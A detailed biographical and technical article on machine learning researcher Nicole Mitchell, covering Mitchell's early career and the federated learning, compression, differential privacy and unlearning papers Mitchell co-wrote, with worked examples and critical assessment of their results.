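# Nicole Mitchell's career and research on federated learning and privacy

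## Education, career and collaborators in the public record

Nicole Mitchell is a machine learning researcher who joined Google Research as an AI resident in February 2021 and has since published on federated learning, privacy and machine unlearning. Mitchell appears in some author lists as Nicole Elyse Mitchell. Every research paper from the Google years has at least three co-authors, and one has thirty-six, so few of the findings can be credited to Mitchell alone.

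### The ideas behind the papers

Companies usually train a model by gathering data on a central server. In federated learning, the data stay with many devices or organisations, called clients, which train one shared model and send back only model updates, the changes they compute to the model's parameters. In each round of the standard method, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the server sends the current model to a sample of clients. Each client trains it for a while on local data and returns its update. The server averages these updates, often giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the shared model.

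A model update can still reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. In a common design, clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. The sum and the finished model can also leak information. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much one record or one person can change what a computation outputs. If datasets D and D′ differ only in that record or person, then for any set of outputs S, a differentially private procedure M satisfies Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger protection. Training achieves this protection by bounding each contribution and adding noise. User-level differential privacy protects everything one person contributed, not just one training example.

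Machine unlearning aims to remove certain data from a model that has already been trained. The usual standard is retraining from scratch without those data, but this takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for less demanding procedures with nearly the same result. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) reviews a common formal definition, which uses the inequality above to require that the unlearned and retrained models have nearly the same distribution. The term is used more broadly for generative AI. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024), which Mitchell co-wrote, distinguishes removing the influence of training data from output suppression, which makes a system less likely to show certain content but leaves that influence in place.

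### From Rice University to Google

The main source for Mitchell's early career is a two-page CV dated 13 March 2022 (Mitchell 2022). Mitchell earned a bachelor's degree in December 2018 and a master's in May 2020, both in computer science from Rice University in Houston.

Mitchell first spent two summers working in industry. At the payments company Square in 2017, Mitchell worked on the calendar of an appointments app and, by Mitchell's own account, cut the processor time it needed sixteenfold. Mitchell also worked on a machine learning tool at Square that let merchants compare their prices with those of nearby sellers. The tool found comparable sales by grouping transactions with word2vec, a method that turns words into lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. At Apple in 2018, Mitchell built a system that monitored iCloud server logs for drops in quality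 of service and, according to Mitchell's CV, detected one or two critical problems a day that had previously gone unnoticed.

Mitchell began research in January 2018 in the laboratory of Lydia Kavraki, who was also Mitchell's master's adviser. Kavraki is a professor of computer science and bioengineering at Rice and works on computational methods for biology and medicine. Mitchell's first project concerned peptide docking, the prediction of how a short chain of amino acids will fit into a protein. The laboratory's program, DINC, docks peptides incrementally. Mitchell made it more robust in unusual cases, then designed re-docking experiments, in which a program has to recover a known binding position, and automated them on a supercomputer. The results went into a 2019 journal article with Didier Devaurs as first author.

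After working on proteins, Mitchell turned to drugs in the master's thesis. When an enzyme breaks down a drug, certain atoms in the molecule undergo structural changes. Chemists call these atoms sites of metabolism, and knowing them early helps in designing a drug that neither loses its effect too soon nor turns into something toxic. Mitchell (2020) treated a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, so the task was to classify each node as a site of metabolism or not.

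A classifier needs a numerical description of each atom, and the thesis compared two ways of producing one. The standard fingerprint applies a fixed rule to an atom and its surroundings, so it gives the same description whatever the task. A graph convolutional network is a neural network that repeatedly combines an atom's description with those of its neighbours. It learns how to combine them during training, so its descriptions fit the task. According to the thesis abstract, nobody had yet tried this approach on sites of metabolism.

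The two methods performed about equally well on a dataset common in the field. The network did better when the starting graphs lacked rich electrochemical information about the atoms. This is some evidence that learned descriptions could replace features that experts now work out by hand, often with costly experiments. But the network needed more data and had more settings to tune, and both methods depended on tuning to the particular enzyme. Mitchell predicted, but did not show, that the network would reliably perform better with enough data. The laboratory shared Mitchell's wider aim. In AIhub's *Prediction of drug metabolites using deep learning* (2020), Kavraki described a related system that matched rule-based methods without hand-written rules.

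From January to August 2020, Mitchell was one of ten graduate students in Developing Civic Scientist Leaders, a programme at Rice's Baker Institute for Public Policy with a weekly seminar on how federal policymaking works. As part of the programme, Mitchell wrote an op-ed and one-page briefs in favour of funding basic research, for use in visits to Congress. The op-ed is presumably "Sears: Once your Ordinary Department Store, Now a Vehicle for Tech Sector Gentrification", which the CV lists as a solo post on the institute's blog in April 2020.

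The building is almost certainly the old Sears store in Midtown Houston, which city leaders had chosen as the centre of an "innovation district". A few months earlier, Martin (2019) had reported in *Gentrification A Big Concern For Some, As Houston Builds Its Innovation District* that some residents of the nearby Third Ward, a historically African American neighbourhood, feared what the project would do to the area. Mitchell's piece is an early public statement on a policy question under Mitchell's name alone, and its title makes Mitchell's sympathies fairly plain. The CV gives only the title, so it does not show what Mitchell argued.

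Mitchell worked in Kavraki's laboratory until October 2020 and began the Google AI Residency in San Francisco in February 2021. During the residency, Mitchell designed a way to compress the model updates that clients send in federated learning, implemented compression methods in TensorFlow Federated, Google's open-source software for federated learning research, and gave a talk on the work at an internal Google research conference. As of March 2022, Mitchell's CV listed adding the method to the system Google uses for federated learning in its products as "in flight", meaning the work was unfinished. The CV is not evidence that the method ever ran on people's phones.

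An undated personal page dates from slightly later, when the residency was about to end and Mitchell was looking for a full-time research post. Mitchell lists interests in using both theory and experiment to design efficient systems, in applications to health and the environment, and in the place of the work in "the socio-technical landscape".

### Publications and co-authors

The table below combines the CV with the *Nicole Mitchell* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, and with two similar sources that include later papers, RankDBLP and the *Nicole Mitchell* page on csauthors.net. A preprint and its published version share a row. The table omits posters, blog posts and a 2022 public explainer of federated learning.

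| Year | Title | Venue | Mitchell's place | Main co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Using parallelized incremental meta-docking can solve the conformational sampling issue… | BMC Molecular and Cell Biology | 4th of 7 | Didier Devaurs, Lydia Kavraki |
| 2020 | Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Sites of Metabolism in Drugs | Master's thesis, Rice University | Sole author | None |
| 2022 | Optimizing the Communication-Accuracy Trade-off in Federated Learning with Rate-Distortion Theory | Preprint | 1st of 4 | Johannes Ballé, Zachary Charles, Jakub Konečný |
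| 2023 | A Rate-Distortion View on Model Updates | Tiny Papers track, ICLR | 1st of 4 | Ballé, Charles, Konečný |
| 2023 | Towards Federated Foundation Models | NeurIPS, datasets and benchmarks track | 2nd of 5 | Charles, Krishna Pillutla, Zachary Garrett |
| 2023, 2024 | JaxPruner | Preprint, then CPAL | 3rd of 25 | Joo Hyung Lee, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Utku Evci |
| 2023, 2024 | Leveraging Function Space Aggregation for Federated Learning at Scale | Preprint, then Transactions on Machine Learning Research | 2nd of 5 | Nikita Dhawan, Charles, Garrett, Dziugaite |
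| 2024, 2025 | Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy; then Learning with User-Level Differential Privacy Under Fixed Compute Budgets | Preprint, then SaTML | 5th of 7 | Charles, Brendan McMahan, Pillutla |
| 2024, 2025 | Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think | Preprint, then NeurIPS | 14th of 35, then 13th of 37 | A. Feder Cooper, Katherine Lee, Peter Kairouz, Eleni Triantafillou |
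| 2025, 2026 | Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) | Preprint, then ICLR | 3rd of 7 | Stefan Schoepf, Michael Mozer, Kairouz, Triantafillou |

ICLR and NeurIPS are leading general machine learning conferences, while CPAL and SaTML are smaller meetings on efficient models and security, respectively. The user-level privacy paper has different titles in its preprint and conference versions, but both list the same seven people in the same order, so they are very probably the same work.

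By custom, the first author of a machine learning paper has done the most work. Both compression papers list Mitchell first, followed by three people in alphabetical order, which suggests that the order was deliberate. The user-level privacy paper lists its seven authors alphabetically, so Mitchell's fifth place doesn't indicate who did what. In the policy paper's long author list, Cooper and colleagues mark eight people as first authors, and Mitchell is not among them.

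Zachary Charles co-wrote all five of the federated learning and user-level privacy papers. Johannes Ballé and Jakub Konečný worked with Mitchell on compression during the residency and are co-authors on the first two. Ballé's background is in data compression, especially of images, and Konečný co-wrote some of the 2016 papers that introduced federated learning. Zachary Garrett joined for the two papers on training at larger scale. Krishna Pillutla co-wrote one of those, the dataset paper, as well as the user-level privacy paper. Brendan McMahan, first author of the paper that introduced FedAvg, also joined for the user-level privacy paper.

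*JaxPruner* is a software library for research on sparsity, which means setting many of a neural network's parameters to zero to make it smaller or reduce the computation it needs. One of its authors, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and, according to Mila's page *Gintare Karolina Dziugaite*, well known for work on sparsity. Dziugaite is also the last author of the 2024 paper on aggregating clients' models.

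Mitchell's research turned to unlearning in the second half of 2024. The user-level privacy preprint came out in July and the first unlearning paper in December, and all of Mitchell's new work since then has been about unlearning. Some federated learning papers have later dates only because their preprints took time to get through review. Nobody who co-wrote a federated learning, user-level privacy or sparsity paper with Mitchell is a co-author of either unlearning paper.

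Eleni Triantafillou and Peter Kairouz worked on both papers. Triantafillou, at Google DeepMind, was established in unlearning well before Mitchell's first paper on it and helped launch a public competition on the subject. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) presented the competition in June 2023 in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*. In the 2026 paper on definitions, Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for reversing the effect of specific examples and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Michael Mozer and Georgios Kaissis, who also worked on the REM paper, contributed to the definitions paper, but Mitchell did not.

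Kairouz, first author of a much-cited 2019 survey of open problems in federated learning, loosely links the two periods but appears with Mitchell only on the unlearning papers. More recently, Kairouz has worked on generating text under differential privacy, the subject of a paper in Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026).

Mitchell has not publicly explained the change of subject. Moving to unlearning would be a natural step for someone working on privacy, since differential privacy limits a person's influence on a model in advance and unlearning tries to remove that influence afterwards.

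### The quality of the record

The public record up to 2022 is good, though mostly self-reported. The CV and personal page match on the degrees, adviser and residency, and the thesis and papers confirm the research. The CV is the only source for the internship figures and the Baker Institute programme.

No comparable source covers the period after that. Mitchell's Google Research staff profile gives no job title. It describes Mitchell's interests as trustworthy and efficient machine learning, with recent work on federated learning, and lists four publications, none of them about unlearning. The profile is evidently out of date and would mislead readers about Mitchell's work since 2024.

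The bibliography site dblp lists four reviews of books on librarianship, published from 2008 to 2011, under Mitchell's name. The first appeared ten years before Mitchell's bachelor's degree, and all four are plainly by another Nicole Mitchell. The other two bibliography sites make the same mistake, so the total of "at least 13 papers" on csauthors.net is not a reliable count of this Mitchell's papers. All three sites omit the 2019 docking article.

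The only job description that seems current comes from the weakest source, The Org's *Nicole Mitchell*, a page in a directory of companies and their staff. It lists Mitchell as a "Research Scientist" at Google Research working on "models that forget", and cites no sources. The description fits the recent papers, and the title would be ordinary for someone with this record. But the page also lists an internship at Facebook that is absent from the CV. This may not be an error, since a two-page CV can leave out a summer job, though it is a reason not to rely on the page for anything that no other source supports.

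Affiliations on papers are better evidence of where Mitchell works, though not of the job title. The October 2025 version of the policy paper lists Mitchell's affiliation as Google. The conference version of *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) lists it as Google Research. Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026) includes the REM paper in the company's programme for the April 2026 ICLR meeting in Rio de Janeiro, but the affiliation may date from the paper's submission months earlier. Mitchell was probably still at Google Research in late 2026, but the dated evidence stops in April.

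## Simulation experiments on federated learning

All of Mitchell's experiments on federated learning are simulations. The researchers divide a public dataset among simulated clients, such as forum users or websites, and run every client's training on machines in a data centre. This is an inexpensive way to compare methods under the same conditions. Mitchell and various co-authors used it to study two practical problems. Model updates are large, and clients with different data produce conflicting updates to the shared model.

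### Compressing model updates

A client normally sends one 32-bit number for each parameter, so an update to a model with ten million parameters takes 40 megabytes, which is a lot for a phone to upload repeatedly. In *Optimizing the Communication-Accuracy Trade-off in Federated Learning with Rate-Distortion Theory*, Mitchell, Charles and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to send far fewer bits with little loss of accuracy.

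Many compression methods store the error they make in one round and correct for it in the next. This doesn't suit training across millions of phones, where a given phone may take part only once. The new method therefore needs no memory of earlier rounds. It relies on the team's finding that, across tasks, layers and rounds, most of the numbers in the updates are at or near zero and a few are much larger.

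The client first divides each number u by a step size Δ, then randomly rounds the result up or down to a whole number. The probability of rounding up is u/Δ − ⌊u/Δ⌋, so a quotient of 0.3 becomes 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. A single rounded number can be well off, but the errors average zero and tend to cancel out when the server combines many clients' numbers. Random rounding worked better than ordinary rounding in the experiments.

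Most of the rounded numbers are zeros, so the client sends the length of each run of zeros, then the sign and size of the number that follows. It writes lengths and sizes in Elias gamma code, which gives small whole numbers short codewords. Each codeword is the number in binary, preceded by one zero for every binary digit after the first, so 1 is written as 1, 2 as 010, 3 as 011 and 4 as 00100. The code cannot represent zero, so the client adds one to the length of each run.

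The rounded update (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −2) then looks like this:

| Part of the update | What the client sends | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Three zeros | Codeword for 4 (00100) | 5 |
| 1 | Sign, then codeword for 1 (1) | 2 |
| Two zeros | Codeword for 3 (011) | 3 |
| −2 | Sign, then codeword for 2 (010) | 4 |

The total is 14 bits, compared with 224 for seven 32-bit numbers. Longer runs of zeros save much more. A thousand zeros followed by a 1 take 21 bits, or about 0.02 bits per number, so the average can fall far below one bit per parameter.

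A larger Δ means fewer bits but more error. In rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with this trade-off, the goal is to minimise R + λD. R is the number of bits sent, D is the distortion (the summed squared difference between the original updates and what the server decodes), and λ is the number of extra bits worth sending to reduce D by one unit. The team cared most about the accuracy of the final model, but a client can't calculate that from its own update. It can calculate D, which was a good guide to final accuracy in the experiments.

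Every client should use the same λ. If one client used ten bits to remove a unit of distortion that another could remove with two, moving bits from the first to the second would reduce the total distortion without using more bits. In principle, each client would still have to search for the Δ that suits its own update, which is a lot of computation for a phone. Mitchell and colleagues ran this search on the simulated clients and found that, for a given λ, nearly all of them settled on about the same Δ, regardless of the round. The server can therefore choose one Δ for all clients and skip the search. This finding is empirical and has not been proved as a theorem, but it held for every task and model they tried.

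The experiments covered four tasks:

- recognising objects in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided among 500 artificial clients
- recognising handwritten characters in EMNIST, where each of 3,400 clients is one writer
- predicting the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, where each of some 342,000 clients is one user
- predicting the tags on Stack Overflow posts.

Each run had 1,500 rounds with 50 randomly chosen clients per round, and the team repeated it five times. They compared their method with four others. Top-K sends only the largest numbers in an update. 3LC rounds every number to one of three values. DRIVE mixes an update's numbers together with a random rotation, then sends one bit for each. QSGD is the most similar to the team's method. It also uses random rounding and Elias codes, but first scales all clients' updates to the same overall magnitude.

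The new method clearly beat Top-K, DRIVE and 3LC. It was about level with QSGD on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST and visibly better on the two Stack Overflow tasks. The comparison put 3LC at a disadvantage because it had to run without its usual correction for earlier errors. That's reasonable for phones, but it makes the result less informative about data centres, where machines can keep a record of those errors.

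Two of the findings went against common practice. Random rotation spreads a few large numbers over all the coordinates, which destroys the runs of zeros that let an update be sent in few bits. It made results considerably worse on EMNIST and Stack Overflow but only slightly worse on CIFAR-100, where updates have fewer zeros. Scaling each client's update separately, as QSGD does, amounts to giving each client a different Δ. This hardly matters when clients hold equal amounts of data, as in CIFAR-100, but it wastes bits when the amounts vary as much as they do among Stack Overflow users. These findings are also the core of the short version, *A Rate-Distortion View on Model Updates*, which Mitchell, Ballé and colleagues (2023) presented in ICLR's Tiny Papers track in May 2023.

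Mitchell's CV lists a cut from 32 bits per parameter to 0.1 "without degrading accuracy on several benchmarks". This would shrink the update for a ten-million-parameter model from 40 megabytes to about 125 kilobytes. The paper presents the trade-off between compression and accuracy as curves, and the saving depends on the task and on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

The main weakness is that Mitchell and colleagues left compatibility with privacy protocols to future work. Secure aggregation works better with codes that use the same number of bits for every number, while this method saves bits by varying the lengths. Earlier researchers had chosen fixed-length codes for this reason, and a random rotation makes such codes less wasteful. So the finding against rotation applies to systems that can use variable-length codes, which may exclude those that need secure aggregation.

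Mitchell also worked on making the model itself sparser. *JaxPruner* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) provides interchangeable methods for choosing which parameters to set to zero. In a federated test on EMNIST, the best method matched the full model's 86.2% accuracy with 80% of the parameters set to zero, while choosing parameters at random gave 83.5%.

### Dataset Grouper and training at larger scale

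The compression experiments used small models. The language model was a recurrent network, a type that transformers had already replaced in the most advanced language models. One obstacle to using larger models was a lack of suitable data. Ordinary text collections don't record which client each example belongs to, and the largest existing federated text dataset the team surveyed had 4.3 billion words. In *Towards Federated Foundation Models* (2023), Charles, Mitchell and colleagues introduced Dataset Grouper, a library that turns ordinary datasets into federated ones. Charles, Mitchell and Pillutla contributed equally to the paper.

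The library's user writes a function that takes one example and returns the name of its group. For web pages, this could be the site's domain, so that all articles from one newspaper form one client. The function processes each example separately, so many machines can group a huge dataset at once, but the user can't assign an example based on where other examples went.

The library then supplies the groups as a shuffled stream. A training program takes whichever clients come next and can't request a particular one. This restriction makes reading much faster. On a collection of 18,000 books, with one book per client, a single processor read everything in about three minutes. Reading the collection in a format that allows access to any client took more than two hours, and loading it all into memory failed.

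The team's largest dataset, FedC4, divides C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web, into 15.6 million clients with 132 billion words in total. They used it to train a language model with 108 million parameters from scratch, and later one with a billion. They knew of no earlier federated training at this scale.

They trained the smaller model in two ways. With FedAvg, each client took 64 training steps on its own copy of the model before reporting back. With FedSGD, each client computed 64 gradients (directions in which to change the parameters) without moving its copy, and sent their average. The team then tested both models on held-out clients, before and after a short round of fine-tuning on each client's own text. Lower loss is better:

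| Method | Median loss before fine-tuning | Median loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5.64 | 0.012 |
| FedSGD | 4.93 | 3.38 |

FedSGD produced the better general model, but FedAvg's model adapted far better. Charles and colleagues concluded that at this scale FedAvg behaves more like meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly, than like a method for minimising average error. This makes sense because each FedAvg client returns the result of 64 steps of adaptation, so averaging these results moves the shared model towards a good starting point for adaptation.

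The size of the effect is somewhat suspect, though. A loss of 0.012 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 99%, which no language model achieves on ordinary new text. The team measured the loss on the same text they had just used for fine-tuning, and they repeated each client's text until it filled 64 batches. The median client in the FedC4 training data has only 815 words, enough for fewer than ten of the 1,024 sequences in those batches, so much of the drop is probably memorisation. The fine-tuning also used a learning rate chosen for FedAvg. The results show that the FedAvg model changes very quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it would predict a client's next document well.

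A further experiment suggests that FedAvg can combine a low loss before fine-tuning with strong adaptation. When each client took only four steps per round, with the total amount of text unchanged, FedAvg's loss before fine-tuning was 3.8, close to FedSGD's 3.7, and fine-tuning still lowered its loss just as sharply. The team reported only the loss before fine-tuning for the billion-parameter model, so the evidence for meta-learning comes from the smaller model.

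### FedFish and client drift

Longer local training reduces the number of communication rounds needed. But the longer clients train on their own data, the further apart their models move, a problem researchers call client drift. The average of very different models may then work badly for everyone.

Dhawan, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Function Space Aggregation for Federated Learning at Scale*, argued that averaging is part of the problem. FedAvg gives a client the same weight for every parameter, even though a parameter may be vital to one client's predictions and irrelevant to another's. Their alternative, FedFish, is designed to produce a shared model whose outputs match those of each client's model on that client's data. Dhawan, then a student researcher at Google, and Mitchell contributed equally.

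The server can't check the outputs directly, since it doesn't have the data. FedFish estimates the mismatch from the Fisher information F, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter would affect the model's predictions. For client i, with parameters θᵢ, the mismatch of a shared model θ is approximately

½ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ (θⱼ − θᵢⱼ)²,

where j runs over the parameters. Minimising the sum of this over all clients gives a weighted average for each parameter:

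θⱼ = Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ.

Suppose two clients have values 1 and 3 for some parameter, with Fisher weights 9 and 1. FedFish gives (9 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 1.2, while a plain average gives 2. The FedFish result stays closer to the value of the client that depends most on the parameter. The algorithm the team ran also multiplies each weight by the size of the client's dataset, and averages changes to the parameters instead of the parameters themselves. If all the Fisher values are equal, it reduces to FedAvg.

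The formula treats parameters as independent. Dhawan and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue of deep networks, but the formula still did well in their tests. The table gives the shared model's accuracy after the same number of rounds, before any fine-tuning. A local epoch is one pass through a client's data within a round.

| Training data | Local epochs | FedAvg | FedFish |
|---|---|---|---|
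| EMNIST | 8 | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| EMNIST | 16 | 77.5% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 33.3% | 37.7% |
| Stack Overflow | 8 | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Stack Overflow | 16 | 21.8% | 31.3% |

FedFish handles drift much better than FedAvg, but doesn't eliminate it. The difference is clearest on Stack Overflow, where going from 8 to 16 epochs lowered FedAvg's performance by ten percentage points and FedFish's by less than two.

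The paper's best-known figure, a 7% gain over FedAvg, comes from its most favourable comparison. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on FedC4, with 16 local epochs, and then fine-tuned it on a quarter of each Stack Overflow user's data. On a separate half of the data, the FedFish model predicted 26.9% of tokens correctly and the FedAvg model 19.6%, a gain of about seven percentage points, or 37% in relative terms. The gap was 4.8 points after fine-tuning on half of each user's data and 0.7 points without fine-tuning. Halfway through training, FedAvg was ahead in three of the six Stack Overflow comparisons. By the end, FedFish led in all of the language comparisons, but the results tables include no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may not be meaningful.

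Unlike the fine-tuning test with Dataset Grouper, these tests used unseen text, and adaptation helped much less. On C4 itself, fine-tuning on half of a client's data raised FedAvg's accuracy from 31.0% to 32.7%.

The reason FedFish works is less certain. The team measured how much accuracy clients lose when the server replaces their own models with the shared one. If FedFish does better because it matches the clients more closely, this drop should be smaller than with FedAvg. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-100 and in the later rounds on Stack Overflow. On C4, however, FedAvg had the smaller drop in the last fifth of training, yet FedFish still produced the better final model.

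FedFish doubles each client's upload, because the client sends its Fisher values along with its update, and computing those values takes an extra pass through the client's data. On EMNIST, FedFish needed about half as many rounds as FedAvg to reach the same accuracy, so total traffic was about the same. The team tried to avoid the extra pass by reusing gradients from the last local epoch. With 16 local epochs on C4, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 34.0% to 44.3%, but lowered the shared model's accuracy before fine-tuning from 32.4% to 30.3%, slightly below FedAvg. The team reported that the shortcut did not reduce performance, but this is true only of the fine-tuned model.

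### Later work on communication

By 2025 some of Mitchell's co-authors had applied infrequent communication to larger models trained across data centres. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied DiLoCo, a generalisation of FedAvg for training one model across several data centres. Each centre trains its own copy for a set number of steps (30 in the main experiments). The system then averages the changes and applies them to the shared model with momentum, which carries over part of the previous change. Garrett is also an author, and the acknowledgements thank Mitchell.

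The team tuned models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, used the results to predict good settings for larger ones, and tested the predictions at 4 and 10 billion. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two copies reached a loss of 2.086, against 2.090 for conventional training, in which machines synchronise at every step. With four copies the loss was slightly higher, at 2.096. DiLoCo reduced communication by a factor of more than 100. The increase in loss from using many copies shrank as models grew, falling with eight copies from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion.

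This goes well beyond the scale of the 2023 experiments and is good evidence that large models tolerate infrequent synchronisation. It doesn't show that client drift goes away, because DiLoCo's copies received equal shares of each batch from a common dataset, while the clients in FedC4 are separate websites with very different text. The experiments also don't test Mitchell's earlier methods, since Charles and colleagues used a plain average without Fisher weights and saved bandwidth by synchronising less often, not by compressing each update. Their training-time figures come from an idealised model of the network.

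### From simulation to real devices

Simulated clients are more reliable than real phones. In the compression experiments, the server picked 50 clients at random and all 50 replied. Real phones lose their connection or run out of battery, and those available at a given moment are not a random sample of users. Some also reply very late. One paper listed on the Google Research page of Andrew Hard, an engineer who has worked on federated keyboard prediction, examines how well existing algorithms can learn from such devices. Simulations can include delays and dropouts if researchers know how to model them, but these experiments mostly left them out. The experiments also can't show how long a round would take on real phones or how much battery it would use.

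The larger experiments resemble training on phones even less. Charles and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of where the data are and used "federated" for any data divided into groups. At 32 bits per number, an update to the 1.5-billion-parameter FedFish model would take 6 gigabytes, and the Fisher values would take another 6. Phone users would not accept that every round. The results are more relevant to organisations with their own servers, or to smaller models.

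The compression method came closest to real use, but it is unconfirmed whether Google finished adding it to its production system. Neither the papers nor Mitchell's Google Research profile mentions a launch. The code for the method and its experiments is public, so other researchers can use it, but that is not evidence of a launch.

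## Explaining and measuring privacy in federated learning

The simulation experiments dealt little with privacy. Mitchell addressed it directly in a public explainer in 2022 and in a technical paper with six co-authors in 2024.

### The 2022 explainer

*How Federated Learning Protects Privacy* is an interactive web article from November 2022 by PAIR, a Google group that studies how people understand and use AI. The article credits Mitchell and Adam Pearce, though Google's publication page for it lists only Pearce.

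The first example is a spam filter for chat messages. Training it centrally would require users to send all their messages to a server and trust its owner. If each phone trains its own filter, the messages stay private but the filter is weak. When a new car-warranty scam starts, Alice's phone can't recognise it until she has flagged several of the messages, even if Bob has already flagged similar ones. The phones could send their filters to a server for averaging, but this leaks information too. Each filter records how often its user marks particular words as spam, so the server can guess what Alice's messages are about.

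Secure aggregation hides the individual filters. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Alice and Bob agree on 7, Alice and Carol on 2, and Bob and Carol on 4.

| Person | Own number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | +7, +2 | 12 |
| Bob | 5 | −7, +4 | 2 |
| Carol | 4 | −2, −4 | −2 |
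| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server can calculate the total, 12, but not who contributed what. Real systems draw masks from a very large range, so a masked number reveals nothing about the original. If Carol's phone loses its connection before sending, the server gets 14 from Alice and Bob instead of their true total of 8, because Carol's masks aren't there to cancel theirs. Mitchell and Pearce mention more sophisticated protocols that can handle dropouts. Masking also turns zeros into random-looking numbers, which is one reason Mitchell's compression method is hard to combine with secure aggregation.

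The second example is a temperature map. Each user has readings from only a few places, but together they can train a model of the whole area. Four users report cold weather everywhere, and the map gets better for everyone else when the reader removes them. Their thermometers may be broken, or they may have a different idea of what "cold" means. In that case, leaving them out could make the model worse for groups already under-represented in the training data. Mitchell and Pearce add that including everyone often isn't enough for fairness either, and suggest adapting the final model to each person as one promising approach. In practice, the server can't see the training data, so it can't easily tell who the outliers are.

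Outliers also have a privacy problem that secure aggregation doesn't solve. Suppose one potential participant is known for always wearing a sweater and complaining about the cold. If the finished model is less accurate than expected, an observer can infer that this person probably took part. Revealing that hardly matters for a weather map, but it could for a medical trial. Differential privacy keeps the model about the same whether or not that person takes part.

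The noise that differential privacy requires makes the model less accurate. More examples and more users can make up for the lost accuracy but require more computation, so designers have to balance privacy, accuracy and the amount of data. The article also leaves implicit a tension with fairness. Differential privacy limits the influence of outliers the most, and these may be the people the model already serves badly.

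Mitchell and Pearce say that an in-depth discussion of privacy is beyond the article's scope, and that its small simulation may not represent real systems. The demonstration adds noise to the locations that users report, whereas real systems usually clip model updates (limit their size) and add noise to the clipped updates. The article gives no values of ε, so readers don't learn how much protection a given amount of noise provides.

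### From protecting examples to protecting people

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) is about measuring privacy protection. The researchers looked for the best way to fine-tune a language model while protecting everything each person contributed.

Most earlier work on private language models protected individual text records. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), who studied the same problem independently, pointed out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that this protects people unevenly when some contribute more records than others.

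The arithmetic is simplest under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero. If ε is 0.5 per example, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6. For a person with ten examples, this factor is multiplied ten times, giving a limit of e^5, or about 148, and an ε of 5. The median Stack Overflow user in the paper's training data has 183 examples, which would give an ε of 91.5 and practically no guarantee.

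Charles and colleagues compared two ways to provide user-level protection. Both adapt DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, which clips gradients to a maximum length and adds noise to their sum.

| Step | Sampling examples | Sampling users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once, before training, pool at most G examples from each user | Pick a random group of users |
| 2 | Pick a random batch of examples from the pool | Take at most G examples from each of these users |
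| 3 | Clip each example's gradient | Average each user's gradients, then clip the average |
| 4 | Sum the clipped gradients, add noise and update the model | Sum the clipped averages, add noise and update the model |

Training then repeats steps 2 to 4 when sampling examples, and all four when sampling users.

With user sampling, a person contributes at most one clipped gradient per batch, and the standard formulas give the necessary noise. Example sampling is harder to analyse because several of a person's examples can land in the same batch. If a person has G examples and each is selected with probability p, the number in a batch follows the binomial distribution Binomial(G, p). Charles and colleagues proved that the worst case for privacy is equivalent to telling apart two sets of T random numbers, where T is the number of training steps. The first set comes from the normal distribution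 N(0, σ²), where σ is the amount of noise relative to the clipping length. Each number in the second set comes from a normal distribution with the same variance, but with a mean drawn at random from Binomial(G, p).

Earlier researchers had instead used a general rule for converting example-level guarantees into user-level ones. That rule ignores how rarely several of a person's examples land in the same batch. If someone has ten examples and each has a 1% chance of selection, two or more are selected together only about 0.4% of the time. In some settings, ε grew exponentially with G under the old rule but almost linearly under the new calculation. The new bound is also tight, since there are cases where no smaller value would be correct, so loose accounting would not explain example sampling doing worse in a comparison.

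The better method depends partly on how varied each person's data are. When the gradients from a person's examples point in different directions, they partly cancel and their average is short. The team can then clip the average to a smaller length, which reduces the noise needed. For example, the average of 16 gradients of equal length, all at right angles, is a quarter as long as each one. If the gradients all point the same way, averaging doesn't shorten them, and example sampling needed less noise in nearly all the cases the team calculated.

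### Testing the two methods on language models

The team fine-tuned a transformer with 350 million parameters on the Stack Overflow data from the compression experiments, which has 135.8 million examples, and on CC-News, which has about 708,000 news articles from 8,759 web domains. Each domain counted as a user. The pre-training was not private, so the team first removed near-duplicates of both datasets from the pre-training text, along with everything from the same websites. Otherwise the model might already have been trained on the material it was supposed to learn privately.

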